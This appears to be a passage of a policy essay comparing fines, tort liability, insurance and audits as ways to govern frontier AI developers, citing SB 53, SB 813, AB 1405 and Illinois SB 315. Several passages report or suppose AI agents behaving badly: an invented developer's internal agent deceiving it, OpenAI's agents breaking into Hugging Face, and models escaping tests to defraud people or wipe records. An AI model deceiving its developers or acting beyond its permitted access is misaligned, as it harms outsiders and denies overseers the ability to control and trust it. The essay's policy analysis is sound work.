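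This answers much of Anthropic's argument from unsettled science, because the state holds each company only to precautions the company chose. If daily log reviews prove useless, Larkfield can replace them with something better and publish the change.

The report's second argument was about learning from accidents. In other fields, governments collect reports of medical complications, equipment failures and near misses, and use them to judge whether a rule would be worth its costs. The final SB 53 falls short of the reasoning behind it because, after the September amendments, an incident that harms nobody, such as a near miss, can count only if a model deceives its developer.

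The working group also noticed a gap in whistleblower law. A company that releases a model without following its own safety policy may create a danger without breaking any law, so an employee who reports it may have no protection. SB 53 closes much of this gap by making a company's breach of its safety framework a violation of the act.

None of this by itself requires fines, since companies could disclose voluntarily, and many already did. The legislature found that the major developers had made safety frameworks an industry practice, but that not all of them reported consistently or in enough detail. Anthropic, supporting the bill, warned that companies with increasingly powerful models could face growing pressure to cut back their safety and disclosure programs to compete. A legal duty protects a candid company from rivals who say less. Anthropic had an interest in this argument, because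 it already published most of what the bill required and would have had less to change than a more secretive competitor, but that doesn't affect whether the argument is sound.

To support disclosure, the fines must also apply before harm occurs. Most missing reports will not conceal a coming disaster, so a company fined only for those that do could usually omit reports without penalty. Outsiders would then lose the ordinary reports they need for comparison when something unusual appears.

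The working group did not think disclosure was enough, because developers can share only what they know. In its report, it called independent assessment essential for building evidence about risks. It also warned against thresholds based on a company's size, since small companies such as China's DeepSeek can build influential and potentially risky models. The legislature dropped the audits and tied the penalties to revenue anyway. SB 53 therefore enacts only part of what the report recommended, and the law's critics can fairly cite the report against it.

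### Do enforceable promises become vague ones?

A law that punishes broken promises gives companies a reason to promise less. Larkfield got into trouble because it had made a specific commitment. If its framework had said only that it "monitors internal agents as appropriate", the attorney general would have had to prove that three weeks without a review was inappropriate, probably by calling experts, and Larkfield would have called its own. A well-advised company may conclude that every number and deadline in its framework is a liability. The public would then learn less from the document than it did when publication was voluntary.

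The wording of SB 53 makes this easier. In July, the bill required companies to describe their protocols "in specific detail". The final act requires them to describe how they "approach" each topic. The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups told legislators that they appreciated the change. The final act also dropped the audits, which would have offered another safeguard because auditors would have had to identify any part of a protocol that was too unclear to show whether the company had complied.

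A company can also withdraw a clear promise. It must publish the new version of its framework and a justification within 30 days of making a material change. If Larkfield had formally dropped the daily reviews on the first day, it could probably have gone all three weeks without breaking its framework or telling the public.

One reply from supporters of fines is that a company already violates the act if it publishes a framework that does not comply with it. A statement that the company "takes appropriate measures" hardly describes its approach to anything. This reply is somewhat convincing for empty documents, but much less so for a framework that discusses all ten topics at length and commits the company to very little.

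The ban on misleading statements does more to address vague frameworks. A company can't write a vague framework for the attorney general and then falsely assure customers that it reads every log within a day. It has to make that claim true or leave it out of its sales material, and either may be costly for a company that wants to sell to cautious hospitals and banks.

Publicity might also discourage vagueness. Anyone can compare two frameworks and see which company commits to more, and a company that weakens its framework has to explain why in public. The California Report suggested that disclosure could start a "race to the top" when combined with independent verification. Without that verification, readers can't check whether a company keeps a precise promise, so they have less reason to prefer it to a vague one.

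A precise promise that a company can ignore without consequence gives the public information about its intentions, but not much assurance about its conduct. Some loss of precision may be acceptable if the company has to keep its promise. The size of that loss should depend partly on the size of the penalty. A $1 million ceiling gives a rich company only a modest reason to make its commitments vaguer, and may give it only a modest reason to keep them. Raising the ceiling would strengthen both incentives.

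The objection is a good one against California's wording, but not a good reason to give up on fines. New York's act deals with it better. The two laws require frameworks on the same topics, and Morrison Foerster describes the frameworks as identical, but New York requires each company to describe "in detail" how it handles those topics. The office can also use its rulemaking power to ask for more information. California could go further by bringing back SB 1047's requirement that a protocol be specific enough for an outsider to tell whether the company had followed it. Officials enforcing that rule would judge whether a promise was clear enough to test, not whether it was wise, so Anthropic's worry about premature technical standards would mostly not apply.

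### Do paperwork fines miss dangerous conduct?

The business groups complained that SB 53 would impose a $1 million fine for what might be a "paperwork error". They wanted at least 60 days to correct a violation and thought enforcement should focus on material failures. They also argued that a company might not know all the facts within 15 days of an incident.

The last complaint is weak, because an initial report needs only the date, a short description, the reasons the event qualifies, and whether it involved internal use of the model. The developer can amend the report as it learns more. A right to correct every violation would also be too generous. A company that had hidden an incident for six months could wait for the attorney general to find out, file the report within 60 days, and pay nothing. But the groups were right that $1 million is an alarming ceiling for a clerical mistake,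 and the July scale addressed this concern better than the final act does.

The more serious complaint is that these fines can punish a careful company and spare a reckless one. Suppose one developer tests its models thoroughly but publishes a report two weeks late. Another publishes everything on time, states honestly that it barely tests whether its models can help with biological weapons, and releases a powerful model. Only the first developer has violated SB 53, provided the second follows its own undemanding framework. According to the act's findings, safety will depend partly on developers taking due care, but the act does not require due care or forbid the release of a dangerous model, as SB 1047 would have.

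At least one of the four violations, a company's failure to follow its own framework, involves more than paperwork. The company has failed to do something it promised, such as read logs, test a model or secure its weights. If its framework rules out releasing a model that fails a certain test, releasing the model anyway violates the act. Once a company has made demanding promises, the attorney general can act against a good deal of dangerous conduct before anyone is hurt.

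When a company promises little, supporters have to rely on how others respond to its disclosures. An admission that it hardly tests its model for biological weapons risks could drive away customers and insurers, and could give the legislature the evidence it needs for a stricter law. But these effects may be slow, and the model would be in use in the meantime. A defender of SB 53 can answer that without the law, the state would not have known about the missing tests. That is a strong reason to require disclosure, though disclosure alone leaves the reckless company free to carry on.

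## The case for lawsuits by those who are harmed

Under SB 53, a developer that admits it barely tests its models can still release them. But if one of those models injures someone, that person may be able to sue under tort law, the mostly judge-made law that makes people pay for wrongful harm to others. Tort law already applies to AI companies. Those who would rely on it want legislatures to make such suits easier to win and to let companies choose their own precautions.

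A developer collects the revenue from a new model, while much of the danger falls on outsiders. Law professor Gabriel Weil argues in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024) that liability deals directly with this problem. Suppose daily log reviews would cost Larkfield, the invented developer, $2 million a year and prevent $5 million a year of expected harm to other people. Larkfield saves $2 million by skipping the reviews if it never pays for the harm, but saves $3 million by doing them if it pays for all of it. Full liability therefore gives Larkfield a financial reason to do the reviews even if no official knows they exist.

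Anthropic made a similar argument about deterrence when it opposed parts of SB 1047, but it expected the state to bring most of the lawsuits. An attorney general may be busy with other cases or reluctant to antagonize a large local employer. An injured person needs only a lawyer to sue, and lawyers will often work for a share of the award. Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung pointed out in Lawfare, a legal publication, that even without a trial, the prospect of a costly settlement can push companies toward safer practices. They saw tort law as a way to fill gaps until regulation is in place, whereas Weil wants it to play the central role.

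### Negligence, strict liability and product liability

Ordinary negligence is the only kind of tort liability that clearly applies to AI developers today, according to *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (Ramakrishnan 2026). The claimant must show that the developer owed a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care, and thereby caused an injury. To economists, a company fails to take reasonable care if it omits a precaution that costs less than the harm it would be expected to prevent. By that test Larkfield was careless, because it saved $2 million and exposed others to $5 million of expected harm. In a real case nobody has such figures, so experts argue about what a sensible developer would have done.

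Strict liability removes that argument, because the defendant pays even if it was careful. Weil's examples in *Your AI Breaks It?* are a neighbor's dynamite and pet tiger. Courts apply strict liability to uncommon activities that can put others in great danger even when people take care, and Weil wants them to treat frontier AI the same way. One advantage is that a developer would have to pay for harm that happens even after it has taken every precaution a court would think to ask for, so it would have a reason to look for better precautions or postpone a release.

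Ramakrishnan prefers a negligence standard. He argues that developers don't collect all the benefits of their models, so they might withhold useful abilities from the public if they had to pay for all the harm. For example, a model that finds software flaws helps a hospital network's defenders as well as its attackers. A court applying negligence can weigh those benefits when it decides whether releasing the model was reasonable.

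Product liability applies to sellers of defective goods. If an individual item leaves the factory with a fault, the maker is strictly liable. In *How Should AI Liability Work*, policy researcher Dean Ball explained that if the whole design is faulty, courts now tend to weigh its risks against its usefulness, much as they do in negligence cases. Ramakrishnan notes that no state court has clearly decided whether software is a product or a service.

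| Claim | What the injured person must show | Main weakness against a frontier developer |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence | The developer was careless and this caused the injury | The evidence of carelessness is inside the company |
| Strict liability | The developer's abnormally dangerous activity caused the injury | Courts may not put AI in this category |
| Product liability | A defect in the product caused the injury | It may not apply to software, and does not reach a model used only inside the company |

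The last weakness would matter in a case like Larkfield's. If the company's internal agent had broken into a hospital's computers and a patient had died, Larkfield would not have sold anyone a defective product, but the family could still have sued for negligence. Ramakrishnan finds the same gap with stolen models and with many models that developers release for anyone to download and modify.

To help claimants who lack evidence, he would let a jury infer carelessness from a model's behavior alone when the model has plainly malfunctioned. He thinks victims of shocking behavior could probably win without this inference by finding enough evidence in the company's files. But finding it costs money, and a claimant facing years of expert testimony may accept a poor settlement or never sue.

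The first large group of cases concerns chatbots. A federal trial court in Florida refused to dismiss a suit against Character.AI over a boy's suicide, and in January 2026 the company and Google agreed to settle that case and four related ones. Claimants filed at least seven suits against OpenAI on a single day in November 2025. These cases show that private plaintiffs will sue AI companies without waiting for officials. They are much weaker evidence about catastrophes, because each concerns an identifiable user whose conversations with the chatbot are on record.

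### Causation, misuse and financial loss

Lior (2024) complained in *Holding AI Accountable* that scholars of AI liability had largely avoided causation because it is so hard to tell whether AI caused a given accident. If a criminal used a chatbot to write part of a program that shut down a water company, the company would have to show that the attack would probably have failed, or done less damage, without the chatbot's help. The criminal, if anyone ever found him, might say that he could have used another model or a textbook. If someone releases an engineered virus, investigators may never learn whether a model helped, or which one.

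The claimant must also show that the harm was a sufficiently foreseeable result of the defendant's conduct. A crime by someone else makes this harder to show but does not always defeat the claim. A developer that ignored repeated warnings about the criminal's account would have a weaker defense than one the criminal had deceived with a plausible story. Ramakrishnan thinks a developer can be liable for negligence if it carelessly entrusts a dangerous model to the wrong person, even if the model works as designed.

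Another obstacle for many victims is that negligence law covers pure economic loss only in narrow circumstances. Pure economic loss is lost money that does not result from injury to the victim's body or property. In Ramakrishnan's example, an AI sales agent malfunctions and defrauds a consumer. Under existing doctrine, the developer would owe the consumer no duty of care, even if it was careless. The same rule could bar claims by most businesses hurt by a large cyberattack. If an attack closed a port for a week, a shipping company whose vessels were undamaged would usually be unable to recover its lost income.

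Judges apply this rule because one accident can cost thousands of businesses money, and no company could pay them all. Ramakrishnan would make a limited exception, requiring developers to take care not to release agents that do things that would be crimes or intentional torts if a person did them. The defrauded consumer could then sue. The shipping company presumably could too if the agent had attacked the port on its own initiative, but probably not if the agent had only made an expensive scheduling error.

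### Shavell's four factors

In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), the economist Steven Shavell identified four factors that determine whether lawsuits or safety regulation works better: who knows more about the risk, whether the responsible party can pay for the harm, how likely that party is to escape a lawsuit, and what each system costs to run.

**Knowledge.** If companies know more than officials about the dangers of their work and how to reduce them, it makes sense to let companies choose the precautions and pay for mistakes. Frontier developers know more about their own models than any state agency does, but Ramakrishnan points out that the best ways to draw out a model's abilities, including harmful ones, may emerge only after its release. Liability cannot make a company guard against a danger it doesn't know about. On balance this factor favors lawsuits, though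 less strongly than it would in an older industry where companies understand their products.

Liability deters a company less when the harm it might cause exceeds everything it owns. A large developer can pay damages when a chatbot injures one person, but it might not be able to pay for the disasters that SB 53 addresses, which is an argument for regulation.

**Escaping suit.** A company has less reason to be careful if victims are unlikely to sue it successfully. Victims may not know what hurt them, or may each have lost too little to justify hiring a lawyer. Class actions, such as those under Illinois's biometric privacy law, can combine small losses into one suit, but they don't help victims identify the model behind an anonymous attack. Nobody can sue over a near miss such as Larkfield's, because nobody has suffered a loss. The chance of escaping suit therefore also favors regulation,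 at least for misuse and near misses.

**Administrative cost.** Lawsuits cost money only when something has gone wrong, whereas a regulator has to inspect everyone, including those who are careful. The saving is large when the state would otherwise inspect a million drivers, but much smaller for frontier AI, where SB 53 covers only a handful of companies. Lawsuits are also expensive. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) cites estimates that victims receive roughly half of the money paid out in tort cases, with the rest going to lawyers and other expenses. In a federal program that compensates people injured by vaccines without a tort suit, victims receive about 85%.

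Together, the factors support private lawsuits for ordinary injuries and some form of earlier supervision for catastrophes. In *A Model of the Optimal Use of Liability and Safety Regulation* (1984), Shavell showed that regulators set imperfect rules because they lack information, while liability gives imperfect incentives because some defendants escape suit or cannot pay. He concluded that society generally does best to use both.

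### Weil's damages for near misses

Weil accepts that ordinary damages are inadequate for a catastrophe. In the Noema article, he imagined an AI system that kills a million people, a disaster that would bankrupt its developer and exhaust any plausible insurance. Yet he argued in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* that most of the expected harm from AI lies in disasters of this kind. He proposes collecting some of the money earlier, after smaller accidents that show the developer was running such a risk.

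He would do this through punitive damages, which a court adds to the victim's compensation. A simplified example with invented numbers shows how the sum might work. A release has a 1-in-20 chance of causing an accident that costs outsiders $10 million. It also has a 1-in-100,000 chance of a related disaster that kills a million people. If each death counts as a loss of $10 million, the disaster would cost $10 trillion, and the expected cost of running that risk is $100 million:

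$10 trillion × 1/100,000 = $100 million

The developer could never pay $10 trillion, so the court charges it for the risk when the smaller accident happens. Because this occurs only once in 20 releases, the award has to be 20 times the expected cost:

$100 million ÷ 1/20 = $2 billion

A developer deciding whether to release the model would then face an expected punitive award of $100 million, equal to the expected harm from the danger it was creating. It would gain by spending up to that amount to remove the danger.

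A developer might cheat by finding a cheap fix that prevents the small accident but leaves the disaster just as likely. Weil, answering a comment on *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, conceded that companies could have strong incentives to eliminate warning shots without doing much about the catastrophic risk. He therefore wants the formula to depend heavily on how closely the two risks are linked. The award should be large if the steps that would have halved the chance of the accident would also have halved the chance of the disaster. It should be small if those steps would have left the disaster as likely as before, because the accident is then a poor guide to the risk of disaster.

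This is a good answer in theory, but a court would have to estimate the chance of a disaster that has never happened and how a precaution would have changed it. An estimate that is wrong by a factor of ten would turn the $2 billion award into $200 million or $20 billion. Officials who want to act before harm occurs face the same uncertainty, which led Anthropic to prefer waiting. Weil's scheme shares this difficulty, but it gives the court at least one real accident to study.

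Weil has also acknowledged that the scheme would not work well if warning shots are rare, or if the people in charge expect them to be (Weil). If a model's first failure is helping someone start a pandemic, there is no earlier case in which to award damages. A warning shot must also have a victim, because punitive damages are added to compensation. The agent's deception of Larkfield was the kind of warning that Weil wants companies to take seriously, but nobody had anything to be compensated for.

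Courts could not adopt the whole scheme under current law, which requires proof of negligence and greatly limits punitive damages. Weil would change both rules.

### Who would insure a catastrophe?

The other part of Weil's plan is compulsory insurance. According to the Berkman Klein Center's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk*, he would require more cover as a model's potentially dangerous capabilities grow. The insurance would help pay victims, and developers would pay for a remote danger every year through their premiums.

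Insurers may also have reason to fund safety work that no single developer would pay for. An article from LawAI, a legal research institute, compared this with fire insurance. A fire-resistant house also protects the houses next to it, but its owner isn't paid for that. A company that insures most of the street does benefit, because it pays fewer claims when fires don't spread. An insurer that covered several AI developers might similarly pay for research that made all of their models safer.

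Insurers have so far been reluctant to cover AI risks. In 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had been unable to buy enough cover for the lawsuits it might face, according to the economics site Econofact. OpenAI and Anthropic were both considering using investors' money to settle claims (Semafor's *Insurers grapple with covering AI claims* (2025)). Insurers lack the reliable records of AI accidents they need to set prices, and they may be slow to acquire them. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* notes that the cyber insurance market took about 20 years to mature, and even then insurers had no good way to verify their customers' precautions.

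Anthropic has told investors much the same about its own risks. On 26 October 2026, it applied to sell shares to the public (*Form S-1 Registration Statement*), and on 17 November it filed a third amendment (*S-1/A-3*). In the October filing, Anthropic warned that "no single insurer, and potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate," might have the capacity or expertise to cover the harm from a catastrophic AI incident, as quoted in National Law Review's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Raises Big Insurance Question*. It added that it might be unable to get cover for some AI liabilities on reasonable terms, or at all.

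The warning supports Weil's premise that some AI risks are uninsurable, and it comes from a company with a strong interest in appearing insurable. But companies also have good reason to list remote dangers in such a document, since investors may sue over undisclosed risks, so the warning doesn't establish how much insurers could pay. Uninsurable risks also limit what compulsory insurance can achieve. If a state required cover for the worst case, developers might find nobody willing to sell it, and the rule would amount to a ban. Requiring only what insurers now offer would leave most of the losses from a catastrophe uncovered.

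Ball has suggested that a collective scheme, like the federally supported one for nuclear power, might be a longer-term solution. It would at least compensate more victims. Whether it made developers more careful would depend on whether the careless ones paid more into it.

### Objections to liability for users' misuse

Ball objects to lawsuits over harm that a customer causes by misusing a model, but not to all lawsuits against AI companies. He thinks that if a model escaped from a secure test and began defrauding people, its developer could and probably should face liability. That scenario is close to what OpenAI's models did to Hugging Face in July 2026.

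Ball argues mainly by analogy. When someone uses the telephone to defraud thousands of people, the fraudster is liable rather than the telephone company. American law similarly protects other technologies that much of the economy depends on, because they can be misused in endless ways. Ball sees an even greater problem in applying the requirement that harm be foreseeable to AI. People use intelligence in everything they do, so almost any misuse of an artificial version is foreseeable in some sense. He imagines a person who discovers a spring whose water gives apes human intelligence, and asks whether its owner should be liable for everything anyone does with it.

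The spring analogy is a better argument against strict liability than against negligence. Under negligence, a company pays only if it failed to take reasonable care, even if the harm was foreseeable. The owner of the spring would not owe damages for every burglary, but he might if he kept supplying a customer who had said he was planning one. The telephone analogy is also imperfect, because a telephone company only connects the fraudster to his victim, while an AI model can write his script. A developer that keeps control of its model can also monitor requests, refuse dangerous ones and suspend a user's account.

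Developers that publish a model's weights can't do any of this, and Ball's objection is harder to answer in their case. A claimant could always argue that keeping the weights private would have been safer. Ball fears that negligence would in practice become strict liability for anyone who publishes them. A court should also count the benefits of publication, such as the safety research it allows outsiders to do, but a jury facing an injured person may give those benefits little weight.

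Ball also expects claimants to pursue the richest company rather than the most blameworthy. He gives the example of Manus, an AI agent sold by a Chinese startup that used models from Alibaba and Anthropic. If a business's use of Manus had hurt somebody, Anthropic would have been the easiest target, however small its part in the harm. He argues that, over time, judges and juries with no special expertise would write the first real safety standards, and that the questions they answered would depend on which cases happened to come before them. One bad ruling could set the American industry back by months. Most cases settle, so even many suits may produce few precedents to guide developers.

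These costs are real, but dismissing the suits would make victims bear the loss. One reader made this point in reply to Ball's essay, which had proposed that AI companies and their customers divide responsibility by contract. A bystander injured by a careless developer has signed no contract. Either she or the developer must bear the loss, and the developer was in a far better position to prevent it. The reader added that high legal costs also hurt victims, which is a reason to make lawsuits cheaper rather than abolish them. Ball would instead protect developers from misuse suits if they passed audits by approved private bodies, with exceptions for recklessness, deceit and gross negligence.

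Kevin Frazier, another legal scholar, thinks it is too early to rely on tort law because norms for AI are still forming. He also worries that differing state rules would put small developers at a disadvantage (Weil (2025), in *The Case for AI Liability*). His argument about norms is the weaker of the two, since courts judge negligence by what was reasonable given what people knew at the time. His concern about small developers is more persuasive because a startup may not survive even one lawsuit, while a large company can afford to defend many.

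Ramakrishnan warns that liability can discourage developers from investigating and disclosing new risks, although society depends heavily on them to do so. This problem bears more directly on laws like SB 53. A company that tests its model for a danger, finds it and writes a memo has created evidence for future plaintiffs, so its lawyers may prefer that it not run the test. A duty to publish risk assessments helps a little, but SB 53 leaves the choice of tests largely to the company. For this reason Ramakrishnan, who defends negligence suits at length, still thinks government or neutral experts urgently need the power to check developers' work before harm occurs.

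### Liability bills in late 2026

The main federal proposal is the AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced on 29 September 2025. It would let people bring product liability claims under federal law when an AI system causes harm (Senate Judiciary Committee's *Durbin, Hawley Introduce Bill Allowing Victims To Sue AI Companies*). It would also classify AI systems as products, which would settle a question that state courts have left open.

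The bill would let a claimant sue a developer on four grounds, according to the bill tracker PolicyRisk: careless design, inadequate warnings, a broken express promise, and a product that was dangerous when sold. The claimant would still have to prove causation, but in some cases a court could infer a defect from the incident itself, much as Ramakrishnan suggests for negligence. The bill would also treat violations of safety laws as defects. If that clause extends to state laws like SB 53, an injured customer might be able to base a claim on a violation that only the attorney general can pursue now. The bill would override state law only where the two conflict, according to the law firm Leake Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers*.

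Two more senators signed on as cosponsors in March 2026, but as of mid-June the bill's latest recorded action was still its referral to the Judiciary Committee on the day it was introduced (WTFVote's *AI LEAD Act* (2025)). It will lapse if Congress does not pass it before the current term ends in January 2027.

States have done more, mostly about chatbots. California now lets people sue over certain injuries from companion chatbots. Legislators in Michigan proposed letting minors harmed by such chatbots sue, and a Florida bill would have allowed claims of up to $10,000 per violation. Another California statute stops defendants from escaping liability by arguing that the AI acted autonomously, which could also help victims of a frontier model. Larkfield would not be able to use its agent's autonomy as a defense, but a claimant would still have to prove that the company had been careless.

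## The case for auditors and specialist regulators

Injured people can sue only after the harm has happened. Advocates of standing supervision want a qualified outsider to read a developer's files regularly, even when nothing seems wrong. Such an outsider could have caught the skipped log reviews at Larkfield, the hypothetical developer, without a whistleblower or a victim. Courts would be a last resort for the few companies that ignored an auditor or defied a regulator.

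Some advocates want government-licensed private bodies to do the inspecting, while others want a public authority to do it, with powers to demand information, order changes and impose fines.

### Ball's licensed private regulators

The most developed private scheme is the 2025 framework by Ball, the policy researcher who opposes lawsuits over users' misuse of AI models. It builds on "regulatory markets", an idea from the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark, in which private regulators compete for the companies they oversee. Ball's version works as follows:

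1. A legislature sets up a commission of officials and outside experts. The commission licenses private bodies that can show technical competence and independence from the industry.
2. Each private body publishes its own standards for safety and security.
3. A developer that wants to take part chooses a body, which audits it once a year and certifies it if it meets the standards.
4. A certified developer is protected from tort claims over harm that other people cause by misusing its models.
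5. The developer loses this protection if it behaves recklessly, deceitfully or with gross negligence, or if the private body withdraws it because the developer has broken the standards.
6. The commission periodically audits the private bodies and decides whether to renew their licenses. It can revoke the license of a body that has been negligent, for example by ignoring a developer's violations.

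The protection has limits. The state could still sue under its consumer protection statutes, and victims could still sue over a developer's own use of its models. If one of Larkfield's internal agents escaped and wiped a hospital's records, the hospital could sue for ordinary negligence even if Larkfield was certified. But if a customer used Larkfield's model to attack the hospital, the hospital would have to show something worse than ordinary carelessness. Ball would also accept a weaker version in which full protection stopped at, say, $500 million of property damage.

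Ball expects private bodies to know more about the technology than a government agency would, and to be quicker to use AI for testing and monitoring. He wants several of them so that they compete on cost and try different methods. One might specialize in startups that sell AI agents, and another in developers that publish their models' weights. A certificate could also help a developer win business from banks and hospitals, and that business might matter more to the developer than a fine.

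The commission would have no broad power to make rules. This addresses Anthropic's concern in 2024 that the mandate of California's proposed Frontier Model Division was too vague. But if every private body set low standards, the commission could not write better ones and could only refuse or revoke licenses.

A bigger weakness is that developers can choose not to join. Ball sees this as a fair test, since each company can compare private oversight with ordinary liability and choose between them. But a developer that would fail the audit has little reason to join, and ordinary liability does little to deter a company from risking a disaster far larger than it could pay for. The scheme would therefore supervise the developers that expected to pass, and the rest would need some other rule.

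### What California signed in September 2026

Ball was a fellow at Fathom, which later sponsored Senator Jerry McNerney's SB 813, a California bill based on similar ideas. Fathom hoped to become one of the certifying bodies, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813* (2025).

The bill originally gave developers more protection than Ball had proposed. The March 2025 version would have given certified developers a complete defense against claims for injury or property damage, unless the claim alleged intentional misconduct. The defense would have covered gross negligence, and it was not limited to cases where someone else had misused the model. It would have applied if the model was certified when the injury happened, even if the attorney general revoked the certifier's status a week later.

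According to the committee's analysis, immunity gives companies less reason to be careful and makes injured people bear losses they did not cause, and each certifying body would audit its own independence. The California Chamber of Commerce and the Consumer Attorneys of California, whose members represent injured people, both opposed the bill.

The legislature removed the protection in stages. By May 2025 the bill offered certified developers only a rebuttable presumption of reasonable care, meaning that a court would assume they had been careful until the claimant proved otherwise, according to the California Senate Appropriations Committee's *SB 813* (2025). This might have changed little, because claimants in negligence cases already have to prove carelessness. By January 2026 the provisions listed in the California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026) included no liability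 protection.

Governor Newsom signed SB 813 on 9 September 2026. Under the final text, as given in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), an audit performed to a recognized standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm. A jury could treat the audit as evidence of care and still find the developer negligent.

Only a system for accrediting auditors remains. By 1 January 2028, California's Government Operations Agency must decide how an auditor can qualify as an "independent verification organization", a body with proven expertise in assessing the risks of AI models. It must also set procedures for suspending or removing organizations that have conflicts of interest, misrepresent facts or have poor cybersecurity. The act doesn't require any developer to hire one.

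AB 1405, which became law on the same day, regulates the auditors more closely. From 1 January 2029, only auditors on a state registry may sell audits of the internal controls that a company needs to comply with state law, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). The auditor must report whether the company followed its own safety protocols, to the extent the audit covers them, and describe any material gaps in the evidence or access it received. This could help an official decide where to look next, but the act requires the auditor to give the report only to the client.

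McNerney's office called SB 813 a "first-in-the-nation framework" in *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, but the framework is voluntary for developers. As of July 2026, California had not enacted any requirement for independent AI audits, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026), although legislators had put one into several bills, including SB 53. In a letter that the committee quoted, business groups gave one reason, describing the AI auditing industry as "virtually non-existent", with no settled procedures or professional rules.

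California has responded by trying to create qualified auditors before requiring anyone to use them. Few firms will train specialists for customers who may never come, so this order makes sense only if demand appears by itself. The trade group TechNet complained in January that SB 813 lacked clear incentives. The same complaint applies to the final act, which neither offers developers Ball's reward for being audited nor penalizes them for refusing.

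### Auditors who depend on their clients

If developers choose and pay their auditors, the auditors may become lenient. There are so few developers that each client may provide a large share of an auditor's income. An auditor with eight equally valuable clients would lose an eighth of its income if one left over a critical report. Competition among auditors makes this worse, because a developer that dislikes its auditor's findings can switch to a more lenient auditor.

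Pollution audits provide good evidence that auditors have a conflict of interest when the companies they audit choose and pay them. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment with industrial plants in Gujarat, India. Under the existing system, plants chose and paid their auditors, who routinely reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. For some plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had a second team recheck some of their readings. Those auditors reported much more honestly, and the plants they audited cut their pollution. Rechecking would probably work less well for AI, because judging a developer's safety practices is harder than measuring smoke, but auditors chosen and paid by AI developers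 would have the same conflict of interest.

Ball relies mainly on a collective penalty. If the commission revokes a private body's license, every developer that the body had certified loses its protection. Suppose Larkfield and a rival both pick the most lenient body on the market, and the commission revokes that body's license after the rival's poorly supervised model causes a disaster. Larkfield would lose its protection too, so it has a reason to avoid lax certifiers.

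Ball calls this a blunt instrument, and it could be hard to use. In such a small industry, revoking one license might expose half the major developers to lawsuits, including some that had done nothing wrong. Those developers would all lobby against revocation, and a cautious commission might look for reasons to wait. Ball's other suggestions are easier to apply. The law could require staff to sell their shares in AI companies, bar people who had recently worked in the industry from the boards of private bodies, and cap the proportion of staff with an industry background.

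California adopted rules of this kind for individual auditors in AB 1405. Auditors may not evaluate their own work or take on a client when a financial or business interest would reasonably be expected to impair their independence. They may not assign someone to an audit who, within the past year, worked for the client in a responsible role on the matters under review. People working on an audit may not seek a job with the client until it is over. An earlier draft also banned auditors from accepting such a job for 12 months afterward, but the legislature dropped that rule, so they may seek one as soon as the audit ends.

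Employees can report an auditor's misconduct to the state, and the agency can remove an offender from the registry or refer it to the attorney general. Under SB 813, an accredited body may not accept a fee that depends on its findings. These rules are useful against obvious corruption, but both acts still let the developer choose and pay its auditor.

In a policy proposal quoted by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, Anthropic called for government money or pooled funding so that evaluators would not depend financially on any one developer. A shared fund would work best if someone other than the developer also chose the evaluator, as in the Gujarat experiment. Otherwise the evaluator would still have a reason to please developers that might hire it next year.

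Auditors may depend on a developer for the use of its models as well as for fees. According to *California is deciding who may verify AI* on McNerney's website, METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models to investigate how OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. METR used a model from the same family as one that had taken part in the attack. This doesn't mean that METR softened its findings, but a reviewer with no computing budget of its own, including a government agency, may be unable to investigate without the company's help.

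### Compulsory audits in Illinois

Illinois was the first state to require independent safety audits of frontier developers. Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, on 6 July 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). Most of the act follows the California and New York laws. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the audits do not begin until 2028, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026).

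Each developer with more than $500 million in yearly revenue must then hire an outside auditor every year and give it all the materials it reasonably needs. The auditor reports on four main matters:

- whether the developer has substantially complied with the act
- any material deviations, with the reasons for them
- the company's internal controls, including which senior staff are responsible for them
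- the auditor's own methods and conflicts of interest

Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer must publish a high-level summary within 30 days of receiving the audit report, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*. Illinois's attorney general and its emergency management agency can obtain the report. The developer must keep it for the life of the model plus five years, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), so it should still be available if the model causes harm long after its release.

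Only the attorney general can enforce the act. According to a summary by the technology vendor Carahsoft, the act has no private right of action, and the maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. New York has the same maximums, but its new office in the Department of Financial Services can fine developers only over disclosure statements and fees.

For Larkfield, the audit would matter more than the size of the penalty. An auditor would compare the company's promises with its records and should find the missing three weeks. If the lapse was material, the auditor would have to report it, and the attorney general could sue. A yearly audit might still find the lapse almost a year late, so it is much better at exposing bad habits than at stopping an emergency.

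The Illinois auditor checks only compliance with the act, so the act, like SB 53, is weak against a developer that promises little. The act also requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". Accountants have had such standards for decades, but AI auditors have none, so the first AI auditors will in effect have to decide what the phrase means. California's criteria for accrediting auditors, due on the day the Illinois audits begin, could help.

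### The Great American AI Act and Anthropic's change of position

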